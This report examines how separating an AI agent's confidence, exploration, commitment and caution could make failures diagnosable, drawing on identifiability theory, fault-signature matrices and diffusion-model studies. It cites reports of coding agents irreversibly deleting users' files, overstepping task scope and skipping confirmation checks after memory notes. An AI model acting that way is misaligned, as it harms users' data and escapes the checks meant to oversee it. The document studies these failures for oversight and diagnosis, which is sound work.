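# Separable control parameters in AI agents and the diagnosis of failures

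## What are an agent's control parameters, and why separate them?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by repeatedly observing its surroundings, choosing an action and taking it. Two agents with the same task and information can behave differently because one checks more before it acts, or sticks to a plan that the other would have dropped. Control parameters are the quantities behind such differences. They change how an agent decides, not what it is trying to achieve.

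Four control parameters directly affect an agent's risky actions. Confidence is the agent's estimate of the probability that one of its beliefs or answers is right. Exploration is the weight it gives to learning something new over using what already looks best. Commitment is how much contrary evidence it needs before it drops a plan. Caution is how much evidence or safety margin it requires before it acts, especially when the action is hard to undo. A designer can build the four as separate parts, each with its own setting and readout, or train the whole agent on outcomes and let some mixture of them form inside it. People who favour separate parts expect them to make misbehaviour easier to diagnose and oversee.

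Suppose a user tells an agent to free space on a nearly full disk. The agent finds a large folder of old project files, deletes it and reports success. The user then discovers that there was no backup. The log contains little besides the delete command, and at least five different histories could have led to it.

| Cause | What led to the deletion | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Too much confidence | The agent put the chance of a backup at 99% because of the folder's name, when far fewer such folders have one | Correct the estimates against outcomes |
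| Too little exploration | The agent put the chance at 80%; a quick look at the backup server would have settled the matter, but looking carried almost no weight | Raise the value of looking |
| Too much commitment | A backup seemed certain when the agent made its plan; a warning then arrived that the last backup had failed, and the agent carried on | Let less contrary evidence reopen a plan |
| Too little caution | The agent put the chance at 80%, correctly, had no way to learn more, and deleted the folder anyway | Demand more evidence before irreversible acts |
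| Wrong goal | The agent's objective counted free gigabytes and nothing else, so the backup was irrelevant to it | Rewrite the objective |

A repair meant for one cause of failure can be useless or harmful when the cause is different. If the agent's estimate is 99%, raising the threshold for deletion from 90% to 95% changes nothing. If the agent never checks, a higher threshold stops the deletions but also keeps the agent from freeing any space, because its estimate will never rise above the threshold. If the agent has the wrong goal, better estimates help it reach that goal more efficiently.

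*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Deletions made up 39% of the harmful operations, and in 40% of the cases whose outcome is known, nobody could fully undo the damage. The model pursued a different goal from the user's in 76 reports and overstepped the scope of the task in 50. People chose to publish these reports, so they can't be used to estimate how often such accidents happen. The labels also describe only the visible mismatch between what the user requested and what the agent did. An agent that overstepped its task may have been too confident, too quick to act, or too slow to drop a plan.

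Some deletions have none of the five causes in the table. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and wiped the user's home directory, which "~" stands for on the command line. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), described a similar fault in GPT-5.6, in which the model tried to redefine the variable that points to the home directory, to set up a temporary folder, and deleted the home directory instead. In August 2026 a developer lost 700 GB and a week's work to a collision between variables, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. That deletion happened during a safety test, so the agent was, if anything, checking before it acted. These are execution errors, and an agent with all four parameters set well could still make them.

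### Policies, rewards and language-model agents

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods for making sequences of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the standard picture, in which an agent interacts with an environment. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed or estimated to its next action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and learning adjusts the policy to maximise the expected sum of these numbers. The wrong-goal row of the table corresponds to a problem Murphy describes, in which a designer misspecifies the reward function, so the agent maximises the reward but the user still does not get what they wanted.

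A language-model agent, by contrast, is built around a large language model, a network initially trained to predict text. An ordinary program, often called the harness, surrounds the model. It sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with text that names a tool and its arguments, the harness runs the tool and appends the result to the text, and the cycle repeats until a stopping rule applies. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that much of what governs the agent's behaviour is in the harness, outside the network: which tools exist, how often to retry, when to halt and what to remember.

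End-to-end training means training a whole system on its final results, without the designer prescribing any intermediate quantities. The disk-cleaning agent, for example, would receive reward when users were content with the outcome. Nobody would tell it to keep an estimate of whether a backup exists, though it might form one anyway if that helped.

### The simplest formula for each quantity

The agent's confidence, p, is the probability it assigns to a backup existing, given what it has observed so far. These estimates are calibrated if they match how often backups actually exist, so that about 80% of the folders to which the agent assigns p = 0.8 have one.

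Exploration has two common formulas, and they do different things. One is the softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann exploration, under which the agent picks action a with probability

exp(R(a)/τ) / Σ exp(R(b)/τ),

where R(a) is the reward it expects from a, the sum runs over all available actions b, and τ is a "temperature". At a temperature near zero the agent nearly always takes the action that looks best; at a high temperature it picks almost at random. The other formula adds an information bonus, so that an action's score becomes R(a) + A·I(a), where I(a) measures how much the action would teach the agent and A is the weight on learning.

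Suppose deleting the folder immediately has an expected reward of 5, and checking the backup server first has an expected reward of 4 because it takes time. At a temperature of τ = 1, the softmax rule checks first 27% of the time. Raising the temperature brings that figure closer to 50%, but never above it. If τ stays at 1 and the check gets an information bonus of 2, its score rises to 6 and the agent checks first 73% of the time. Random variation is a poor way to get an agent to check before deleting, so the bonus is closer to what "exploration" means in the table.

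Psychologists fit both parameters to human choices at once. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, an experiment in which people chose between a left and a right option, the probability of choosing the right one is

1 / (1 + exp((ΔR + A·ΔI + B)/σ)).

Here ΔR is how much higher the estimated reward is for the left option, and ΔI indicates which option would provide more information. B is a bias towards one side, and σ is decision noise, which plays the same role as the temperature. A change in A counts as directed exploration and a change in σ as random exploration.

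A language-model agent can look in more ways than by fetching a missing fact. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, distinguish acquiring evidence, transforming evidence the agent already has, and probing a system to learn from its response. In the disk example, the agent might query the backup server, sort the folder by date of last use, or try to restore a single file.

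Commitment is the threshold κ that evidence against a plan must exceed before the agent reconsiders it. Let e be the weight of that evidence since the agent adopted the plan. One way to measure e is to add up the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each observation is if the plan is bad than if it is good. A failed-backup warning that is twenty times more likely when no backup exists adds about 3. With κ = 2 the agent reconsiders, and with κ = 5 it deletes the folder. The agent with κ = 5 may well have lowered its estimate p after the warning, but it carried out the plan without using the new estimate.

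A threshold of zero would be no better, because the agent would change course at the slightest doubt. In belief-desire-intention systems, an older family of agent programs, a stated strategy determines when the agent drops an intention it has adopted. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) lists blind, single-minded and open-minded strategies among the variants. Some papers also use "commitment" for something different, the moment at which an agent arrives at a fixed answer or plan, which this report calls settling.

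Caution is the threshold t that p must exceed for the agent to act. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) gives a simple version for a model that may answer a question or decline. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t). If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A mistake loses 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. In the disk example, if losing the files is 99 times as bad as freeing the space is good, the agent should delete them only if p exceeds t = 0.99.

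The derivation also shows that caution is closely tied to the goal. If an agent's reward penalizes lost files too lightly, its threshold will be too low, and an observer who sees only the deletion could attribute it to a flawed goal or to too little caution. Confidence and caution are just as hard to distinguish from a single act, since the observer can infer only that p was above t. Statisticians call quantities collinear when the data are not enough to separate their effects.

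### Three places where a control parameter can live

The simplest control parameter is a number that the designer sets, such as the temperature in the softmax rule or the limit on retries in an agent's harness. Anyone can read and change this number, but it is only as good as the designer's guess.

A control parameter can also be a learned signal used by an explicit rule. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026) describes an agent in which a language model estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether it has enough information to act. Under a fixed rule, the agent executes the task if the estimate is above a threshold and asks a question if it is below. This arrangement is an explicit decision layer, in which the estimate is learned but the choice that follows from it remains visible.

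The last place is a pattern inside a trained network. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains a language model to decide for itself whether to answer or abstain, given a confidence target in the prompt, with no outside rule to turn a score into a decision. Something in the network must then function as p, and something must compare it with t, but no one has labelled either. There are signs that p and t can still be separate. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), how often GPT-4o declined to answer varied smoothly with its previously measured confidence and with the threshold in its instructions, which is consistent with two independent inputs. This evidence covers only answering questions, not commitment, exploration, or agents that act over many steps.

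One quantity can belong to more than one of these places. The designer sets a threshold in a prompt, for example, but the network determines its effect. The same paper on confidence targets describes an earlier attempt, Explicit Risk Thresholding, in which the model did not learn to behave differently for different targets, so the setting did not work properly.

### The claim and its rival

Sun makes the most direct case for separation. If the signals, the rule that picks the action and the execution are distinct components, an engineer can trace a failure to one of them and repair only that one. For the disk-cleaning agent, the engineer would check p, t and the other values at the moment of deletion to find which was wrong.

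Present-day agents show what can happen without such separation. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), simulated users told Claude models to stop asking for confirmation during low-stakes coding chores. The models wrote notes for later use, which were then loaded into fresh sessions with high-stakes tasks. In some tasks the safe course was to ask the user, and in others the agent could run a check itself. The notes made the models less likely to do either. On coding tasks where the agent could do its own checking, Sonnet 4.6 acted without the check in 66% of episodes, compared with less than 1% without notes. The experiment does not show whether one internal quantity drives both habits or whether the models read a note such as "Just proceed" as covering both. A designer would need to know which before choosing a repair.

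Repairs can also change more than one parameter at once. The procedure in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) makes an agent list the ways a proposed action could be wrong, test them with harmless actions, and act only if the tests rule them all out. On difficult tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, it raised the success rate by 14.9 percentage points over the strongest alternative when the underlying model used its thinking mode, and by 25.2 points when it did not. Because the procedure adds exploration and also sets a stricter condition for acting, these figures don't separate the gain due to exploration from the gain due to caution.

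The rival view is that control learned end to end performs better, and that people can inspect it afterwards. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* argues that when control sits outside the network, everything relevant to it has to pass through a narrow channel of text and tool calls, and designers have to know in advance which variables matter. An agent that learns for itself when to seek information, backtrack or stop may adapt better when conditions change. The same paper concedes that such agents are harder to constrain or audit, because fewer of the decisive variables are visible. Inspecting them afterwards therefore depends on methods for reading and altering a network's internal activity, and on whether the network represents its control variables distinctly enough to read. Murphy gives some reason to doubt this for exploration. Policies built on recurrent networks, which carry a memory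 of past observations, typically do not plan to gather information, although further training across many tasks can produce that behaviour.

Control kept outside the network may also not stay there. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes how reinforcement learning on long tool-using tasks gradually moves control from the harness into the model. A threshold could then remain in the configuration file after the network had learned to work around it.

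Confidence, exploration, commitment and caution are only one way to divide an agent's control parameters. Sun's larger example uses two signals, one for whether the agent has enough information and one for whether it is on the right track. The agent in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) emits a list of uncertainty signals at every step, and the designer's prompt specifies which ones. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026) reports that a single confidence score shows that something is wrong but not what, and replaces it with four categories of its own.

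Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding*, separate whether an agent's understanding justifies intervening from how consequential or irreversible the intervention is. They call the latter "commitment", a different sense of the word from persistence with a plan or settling. They also raise an objection that applies to any scheme centred on a probability. An agent can be well calibrated about the questions it has represented and still miss the one that matters. The disk-cleaning agent might be justifiably 99% confident that a backup of the folder exists, yet never have considered that another program was writing to the folder at that moment.

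## When can a failure be traced to one parameter?

One deletion can't show whether the disk-cleaning agent had too much confidence or too little caution. Watching more deletions may not help either, because the two faults can produce exactly the same behavior.

Suppose the agent deletes a folder with probability

P = σ((e + b − T)/τ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

Let e be the probability, given the evidence, that a backup exists, and let b be the agent's overconfidence, so its confidence is p = e + b. T is the agent's caution threshold, and the softness τ controls how strictly the agent follows it. When τ is tiny, the agent always deletes if p is above T and never deletes if p is below T. When τ is larger, it sometimes deletes below T or holds off above it.

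With e = 0.7, b = 0, T = 0.8 and τ = 0.1, the agent deletes 27% of such folders. Raising b to 0.1 increases the rate to 50%, and so does lowering T to 0.7 while b stays at zero. Either change also raises the rate from 73% to 88% for folders with stronger evidence (e = 0.9) and from 5% to 12% for folders with weaker evidence (e = 0.5). The two changes match for every e because b and T enter the formula only through the difference b − T. An engineer who compares many folders can work out τ from how steeply the deletion rate climbs with the evidence, and b − T from the point where the rate passes 50%, but can't determine b or T separately.

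Raising T by 0.1 exactly cancels an overconfidence of 0.1, but only for this decision. If the agent also uses its estimate to tell the user how safe the deletion is, or to choose which folders to archive, it will still be overconfident there.

### What a second observation adds

The calibration gap is the agent's average stated confidence minus the share of folders that have a backup. If the agent reports p accurately, the gap equals b at any threshold. The table below gives the sensitivities, meaning how much each observation changes per unit change in each parameter, for a set of folders half of which the agent deletes.

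| Observation | More overconfidence (b up) | Less caution (T down) |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion rate | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Calibration gap | 1 | 0 |

The 2.5 is the slope of the formula, P(1 − P)/τ = 0.5 × 0.5/0.1, so raising b by 0.01 raises the deletion rate by about 2.5 percentage points. Infinitely many pairs of parameter changes could explain a change in the deletion rate alone. Including the calibration gap leaves only one pair, because the table with both rows is an invertible matrix (its determinant is −2.5). Suppose the deletion rate has risen by 15 percentage points and the calibration gap by 0.04. The 0.04 increase in overconfidence accounts for 10 of the 15 points, so the threshold must have dropped by 0.02 to account for the other 5.

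To diagnose a failure, an engineer needs at least as many independent observations as there are parameters that might have changed. A separated design helps if it supplies those observations, for instance by letting the engineer read p. Giving b and T separate names in the agent's code would not have helped an engineer who could see only the deletions.

The reading of p must also be taken before the threshold can influence it. GPT-4o's previously measured confidence met this condition in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, but confidence measured while the model was following a threshold instruction already reflected its decision to answer or decline. If such a reading moved by 0.9 for each unit drop in T, the second row of the table would be 1 and 0.9, and the determinant would shrink to −0.25. The same experiment provides a real example of a b − T offset.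 At 80% confidence, GPT-4o declined half the time when the instructed threshold was only about 46%. An internal estimate that was too low or an internal threshold that was too high would explain this equally well.

Economists who study human beliefs have had similar trouble with reported confidence. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) points out that people with a stake in an outcome may hold a self-serving belief, or may misreport an accurate one because the questions reward misreporting. An agent trained to win approval for its deletions could have the same incentive. According to *Belief Bias Identification* (2024), a person may arrive at the same overconfident belief by overinterpreting information generally, by favouring information that confirms earlier beliefs, or by optimism. The paper proposes asking for a whole probability distribution instead of a single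 best guess, which gives the analyst more relationships to check for each update.

### Structural and practical identifiability

A parameter is identifiable if an observer can recover its value from the available observations. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, separate two ways this can fail. Their subject is models of cell biology, but the definitions apply to any model with parameters. A parameter θᵢ is structurally identifiable if

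y(θ) = y(θ′) implies θᵢ = θ′ᵢ,

where y(θ) is the model's output under the full set of parameters θ. When only deletions are visible, b and T fail this test, because adding the same amount to both leaves the output unchanged. Practical identifiability depends on the data as well. A parameter has it when the data give its confidence interval finite limits at both ends. More data of the same kind can cure a practical failure, but a structural one needs a new kind of observation or a simpler model.

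The simpler model would replace b and T with a single parameter, d = b − T. It would predict every deletion as accurately as the original does, and an engineer could estimate d precisely, but no repair corresponds to d. Wieland and colleagues make the related point that fixing parameters at assumed values can make a model's predictions less useful for interpretation.

Goals are even harder to identify from behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a policy does not determine a unique pair of reward function and planning algorithm. For example, an agent that maximises a reward and an agent that minimises the negative of that reward make identical choices. Watching the agent in more environments does not remove the ambiguity. Preferring simple explanations does not remove it either, and can leave the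 true pair indistinguishable from others that would lead to very bad decisions. Observers have to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake. The wrong goal listed in the table of causes for the disk-cleaning agent is therefore especially hard to confirm from behaviour.

### How much data a diagnosis needs

The small table of sensitivities is a sensitivity matrix S, whose entry in row i and column j is ∂yᵢ/∂θⱼ, the change in observation i per unit change in parameter j. The rank of S, which is the number of its linearly independent columns, equals the number of parameter combinations that the observations can determine, as *Parameter identifiability in PDE models of fluorescence recovery after photobleaching* (2023) explains. With deletions alone, the rank is 1 and only b − T can be determined. Adding the calibration gap raises the rank to 2.

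Even if S has full rank, noisy observations can make it hard to trace a failure to one parameter. The condition number of S is the ratio of the largest to the smallest effect that parameter changes of the same overall size can have on the observations. It is about 5 for the original table and about 57 for the version in which the threshold also affects the confidence reading. S is still invertible in the second case, but small measurement errors could make a change in b hard to distinguish from a change in T. The condition number depends on the units, so engineers usually scale each observation by its noise before computing it.

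Fisher information combines sensitivity and noise in the matrix F = SᵀWS, where W is a diagonal matrix containing the inverse noise variance of each observation. By the Cramér–Rao bound, the variance of any unbiased estimate of a parameter is at least the corresponding diagonal entry of F⁻¹. *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability* (2024), a study of power systems, treats an F of less than full rank as a sign of a structural failure of identifiability, and an F with some very small eigenvalues as a sign of a practical one.

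For n folders with e = 0.7, of which the agent deletes half, the deletions alone give F = 25n × [1 1; 1 1], where the semicolon separates the rows. This matrix has no inverse for any n, so no number of deletions is enough to tell b from T. If the engineer also finds out which of the n folders had a backup, each answer has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the smallest possible variance for the estimate of b becomes 0.21/n. The standard error is then about 0.10 after 20 folders, which is as large as the overconfidence in the example, and about 0.02 after 400.

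If the engineer knew that T had not changed, the variance of the estimate of b could be as low as 0.034/n, about six times smaller. Estimating both parameters at once multiplies this variance by the variance inflation factor. For two parameters, the factor is 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between their effects across the observations, about 0.92 in this example.

| Correlation r | Variance multiplied by | Standard error multiplied by |
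|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 7.1 |

The middle column is also the factor by which the engineer must multiply the number of observations to recover the lost precision. With more than two parameters, r² is the share of one parameter's effect that a linear combination of the others can reproduce. Four parameters can therefore be nearly collinear even if no two of them are strongly correlated.

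These formulas are exact for linear models and only approximate for a curved rule like σ. Wieland and colleagues give an example where Fisher information produces a finite interval for a parameter whose true interval has no lower limit. They prefer the profile likelihood, which is computed by fixing one parameter at a series of values, refitting all the others each time, and measuring how much worse the fit becomes. For b in the deletion model, the profile is flat because a change in T can always compensate for a change in b. When a parameter is uncertain only because there is too little data, the fit gets worse in one direction and levels off in the other.

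### Three ways to become collinear

The effects of different parameters may be collinear. Overconfidence and low caution, for example, change the deletion rate in the same proportion for every folder, so an engineer needs a different kind of observation to tell them apart.

Two parameters may also be collinear in the values they take during operation. Suppose the log-odds of deletion are c₀ + c₁p − c₂A, where p is confidence and A is the weight on exploration, and a designer has programmed the agent to set A = 1 − p. Substituting gives (c₀ − c₂) + (c₁ + c₂)p. The agent now effectively has one control parameter, because exploration always falls as confidence rises. An analyst can estimate the sum c₁ + c₂ from the log, but not how much of it is due to confidence and how much to exploration. The designer can separate the two effects by breaking the link temporarily, for example by setting A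 at random in some test runs. *Identification of Parameters for Large-scale Kinetic Models* (2019) describes a similar method in chemistry, where experiments with different control inputs can remove correlations between reaction parameters, and notes that this takes a minimum number of distinct inputs.

Finally, limited data can make estimates collinear even when the parameters have different effects. Kurtenbach, Ort and colleagues (2022), in *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, fitted a rule much like the deletion formula to people's choices and could not estimate learning rate and temperature separately. In a task with perfectly consistent feedback, a fast learner who follows learnt values loosely can look like a slow learner who follows them closely. Kurtenbach and colleagues fixed the learning rate at 0.06 and checked that their conclusions held across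 a wide range of other values.

### Coupled and decoupled designs

Mechanical engineers have a related theory of how to choose a system's adjustable parts. Suh (1996), in *Introduction to Axiomatic Design*, writes a design as

FR = A · DP,

where FR lists the functional requirements, DP lists the design parameters that a designer can adjust, and the matrix A holds the effect of each parameter on each requirement. His Independence Axiom requires the designer to keep the functional requirements independent of one another. In an uncoupled design A is diagonal, so each parameter affects one requirement. In a decoupled design A is triangular, with zeros on one side of the diagonal, and the designer can meet every requirement by adjusting the parameters in the right order. Any other design is coupled.

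Suh gives the example of the Newcomen steam engine, which heated a cylinder with steam to push a piston out and then cooled the same cylinder to pull it back. Each step partly undid the other. James Watt moved the cooling to a separate condenser.

Functions can be independent without having separate physical parts. An aluminium drinks can has about twelve functions, by one manufacturer's count, but only three pieces. By the same reasoning, four control parameters could be independent inside a single network, while four software modules could still be coupled. Suh also warns that changing coordinates can make a design matrix diagonal, but the new coordinates may have no physical meaning. The combination b − T has no such meaning.

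A diagnostician uses the same kind of matrix as a designer, but to infer parameter values from observed behaviour rather than to choose values that produce the right behaviour. Putting the calibration gap in the first row of the sensitivity table gives the matrix [1 0; 2.5 2.5], which is triangular. This is why the earlier calculation could find b from the gap, then subtract the effect of b from the deletion rate to get the effect of T. With a diagonal matrix, the engineer could read off both parameters at once. The triangular matrix is sufficient, but any error in b carries over into T.

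An engineer with a computer and an accurate matrix can solve for the parameters even if the design isn't triangular, as long as the matrix is square and has a non-zero determinant. People find coupled systems much harder to adjust. Frey and Hirschi (2002), in *The Effects of Coupling on Parameter Design*, had twelve people move sliders on a screen until a set of gauges reached their targets. With two sliders and two gauges, coupled problems took an average of 40 seconds and uncoupled ones took 24. As the problems grew to five sliders, the time rose linearly for uncoupled systems, but by a factor of about 3.4 per added variable for coupled ones. At that rate, a coupled problem with four parameters takes more than eleven times as long as one with two.

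Frey and Hirschi chose well-conditioned coupled matrices, which a computer could have solved easily. They concluded that coupling should be avoided because human cognition is limited, and that Suh was wrong to treat this as a self-evident principle. Their subjects tuned a system without pen or paper and did not have to explain a failure. Still, the result suggests that separation could matter more for human overseers than for automated diagnosis.

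### Fault signatures

Varga (2019), in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, describes how control engineers diagnose faults using monitors that compare a system's measurements with the predictions of a model of the healthy system. The differences, called residuals, should stay near zero while the system is healthy, whatever its normal inputs, and each should move away from zero when certain faults occur. The engineer records which residuals respond to which faults in a matrix of ones and zeros, where each column is one fault's signature. To identify a fault, the engineer finds the column that matches the set of residuals that have moved away from zero.

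For the disk-cleaning agent, a designer might set up four alarms as follows.

| Alarm | Over-confidence | Too little exploration | Too much commitment | Too little caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence exceeds the actual rate of being right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent checks too rarely | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent carries on too often after a strong warning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Too many deleted folders had no backup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

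The overconfident agent sets off every alarm, because it sees little point in checking and discounts warnings. The agent with too little caution sets off only the last one. The matrix is triangular and its four columns all differ, so the pattern of alarms is enough to identify any one of these faults if it occurs alone. A diagonal matrix, with one alarm for each fault, would be easier to read. *Structural Systems Theory* (2020) gives both diagonal and triangular matrices as examples of forms suitable for fault isolation.

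The fourth alarm alone could not identify the cause, since every fault triggers it. A second alarm that counts complaints about lost files would hardly help, because it would respond to the same faults. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to teams of language-model agents in *AgentSoV*. If one agent searches the web and another writes code from the results, the final answer may look the same whichever agent made the mistake. The search agent's output can show which one did, while another output from later in the chain may add almost nothing. On runs of Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and several specialist agents, monitoring 10% of the stages located faulty steps as well as monitoring all of them. Runs from BFCL, a test of tool use, needed much broader monitoring. On another dataset, hiding the outputs of two particular agents improved the diagnosis.

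Failures can be much harder to attribute when the log omits the agents' inputs and context. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5% in attribution when the diagnostic method could see these as well as the agents' outputs. Experts do not always agree on the origin of a failure. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators independently marked the component responsible for each failure and the step where it began. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. All these results concern where in a run a failure began. They do not show whether the agent was overconfident or incautious at that step.

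### Several faults at once

When two faults occur together, an alarm goes off if either fault alone would trigger it, so the combined pattern has a 1 wherever either column does. An agent with both overconfidence and too little caution sets off all four alarms, as overconfidence alone would. Too little exploration together with too much commitment sets off the last three, which matches no single fault. *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) states that combined signatures can help to isolate simultaneous faults only if they differ from every single-fault column. Even then, different combinations of faults may share a signature. For example, adding too little caution to the second pair would leave its pattern unchanged.

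Diagnosing faults that can occur together can take more alarms than diagnosing faults that occur one at a time. Three alarms can produce seven patterns in which at least one goes off, enough to distinguish four faults that never overlap. If the four faults can overlap, they can occur in fifteen combinations, which take at least four alarms to distinguish. For the linear systems that Varga treats, isolating any number of simultaneous faults takes at least as many measurements as there are faults and unknown disturbances combined. By that rule, four control parameters need at least five measurements if the difficulty of the folders also varies and nobody records it.

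An engineer with a triangular design can partly solve this problem by correcting faults in order. If only the last alarm still goes off when the agent is rerun with the overconfidence corrected, the remaining fault is too little caution. The sizes of the residuals also help, as in the earlier example where overconfidence accounted for 10 of the 15 percentage points and the threshold for 5. That calculation needs accurate sensitivities, which a designer could measure by changing one parameter at a time in fault-injection trials.

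Zhang and colleagues tested their method on runs in which one or more of five agents could carry an injected fault. The agent the method ranked as most suspect was faulty in 89.7% of runs, but the method named the exact set of faulty agents in only 46.8%. Part of the drop is because naming the exact set is harder, as random guessing scored 44.9% at finding one faulty agent and 9.0% at naming the exact set. GPT-5.5, given the whole record of each run, scored 84.2% and 16.5%, so it was nearly as good as the method at finding one faulty agent but far worse at finding them all.

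## Can experts tell from human behaviour which parameter changed?

Psychologists have spent decades trying to infer control parameters from human behaviour. They can't observe a person's caution threshold directly, so they fit a mathematical model to the person's choices and response times and treat the fitted parameters as measurements.

*The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* (Dutilh, Annis and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 73-year-old man and a 22-year-old man who decide as quickly as they can whether strings of letters are real words. The younger man is much faster and the older man is slightly more accurate. The older man might be worse at recognising words, more cautious, or just slower at pressing buttons, and each explanation fits the two men's average speed and accuracy.

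### The diffusion model

Psychologists use the diffusion model more than any other for such tasks. It treats a choice between two answers as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts somewhere between two boundaries, one for each answer. On average, the evidence pushes it towards the correct boundary, but noise moves it back and forth on the way. When it reaches a boundary, the person gives that answer. The response time is how long the total takes to reach the boundary, plus the time the person needs to perceive the stimulus and press the button.

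| Parameter | What it stands for | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation rate, v | Ease: how good the evidence is for this person | Faster and more accurate answers |
| Boundary separation, a | Caution: how much evidence the person demands | Slower and more accurate answers |
| Starting point, z | Bias towards one answer | The favoured answer comes more often and sooner |
| Non-decision time, t₀ | Time for perceiving and pressing | Every answer comes later, with the same accuracy |

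If the total starts halfway between the boundaries and the noise has unit size, the model gives

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−va)),

mean response time = t₀ + (a/2v) · tanh(va/2).

Accuracy depends only on the product of the accumulation rate v and the boundary separation a. An observer who sees only right and wrong answers therefore can't tell a cautious person from a skilled one, just as an engineer who sees only deletions can't tell overconfidence from a low threshold. Response time separates them. With v = 2, a = 1 and t₀ = 0.3 seconds, a person is right 88% of the time and takes 0.49 seconds on average. Doubling either v or a raises accuracy to 98%, but doubling a lengthens the average time to 0.78 seconds, while doubling v shortens it to 0.42 seconds.

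A longer non-decision time raises the average response time, as greater caution does, so experts need the whole distribution of response times to tell the two apart. A longer non-decision time delays quick and slow responses equally, while the wider boundaries that represent greater caution delay slow responses most.

Caution is the only one of an AI agent's four control parameters with a direct counterpart in this model, which is boundary separation. The accumulation rate describes the quality of the evidence, and nothing in the model corresponds to exploration or commitment.

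### A blind test with seventeen teams

Dutilh and colleagues tested whether specialists could use such models to work out what had changed in people's behaviour. Twenty psychology students watched clouds of moving dots and judged whether the dots were drifting left or right. The experimenters varied three things:

- **Ease.** On easy trials 20% of the dots moved together, and on hard trials 10%.
- **Caution.** In some blocks the students saw "too slow" whenever they took longer than 0.8 seconds. In others they saw "error" after a mistake.
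- **Bias.** In some blocks one direction came up twice as often as the other, and the students knew which.

The instructions about speed had a large effect. On hard trials, students got 86% right in an average of 0.75 seconds when aiming for accuracy, and 75% right in 0.52 seconds when aiming for speed.

The experimenters used these trials to assemble 14 data sets, each comparing two conditions, A and B. Together the data sets covered every combination of changes in ease, caution and bias, including no change at all. Seventeen teams of specialists, each choosing a different procedure, analysed the data sets without knowing what the experimenters had varied. For each data set, each team judged whether ease, caution, bias and non-decision time were higher in A, higher in B or the same, making 56 judgements per team.

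| Method | Teams | All judgements correct | Ease, caution and bias | Non-decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple diffusion model | 5 | 74% | 84% | 46% |
| Full diffusion model | 5 | 73% | 82% | 49% |
| Linear ballistic accumulator | 5 | 66% | 59% | 87% |
| No fitted model | 2 | 74% | 73% | 75% |
| All teams | 17 | 71% | 75% | 62% |
| Always answering "no difference" | – | 52% | 36% | 100% |

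The last two columns follow from the scores that Dutilh and colleagues give for each team with and without non-decision time. The simple diffusion model is the one described above, and the full version lets some of its parameters vary from trial to trial. In the linear ballistic accumulator, each answer has its own total, which rises in a straight line, and the first total to reach its threshold determines the answer. The two teams without a fitted model used rules of thumb based on long experience with such models. One rule was to infer a difference in ease if accuracy differed by more than five percentage points.

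The teams did much better than the "no difference" strategy on the three factors the experimenters varied. The team with the best overall score, 84%, used a few short formulas to calculate the simple diffusion model's parameters from averages and variances. It missed four real changes and reported five that the experimenters had not made. The full diffusion model was more complex but no more accurate.

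The diffusion teams had the most trouble with non-decision time. The experimenters had not tried to change it, but these teams usually reported a change when caution differed. In the data set where only caution differed, many of them concluded that the more cautious condition also had a longer non-decision time. Teams using the linear ballistic accumulator tended to conclude instead that the task had become easier. These teams scored 87% on non-decision time, but a team that never reported a change would have scored 100%.

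Most teams also missed the change in bias in three data sets. In all three, students in the biased condition were also told to aim for accuracy, and under those instructions their answers showed no measurable bias, so there was probably no change for the teams to detect.

The specialists could agree and still be wrong. In one data set, the experimenters had changed caution and bias but not ease, yet the great majority of teams reported a difference in ease.

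### When one change moves several estimates

This scoring assumes selective influence, meaning that each experimental change affects only its intended parameter. An earlier experiment that Dutilh and colleagues describe had already given reason to doubt this. People judged which of two colours was more common in a square, and encouraging them to be careful raised their estimated boundary separation, as intended, but also their estimated non-decision time.

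People aiming for accuracy may also take in better evidence because they try harder, or check that they have the right button before they press it. Dutilh and colleagues therefore rescored the same judgements under two other assumptions.

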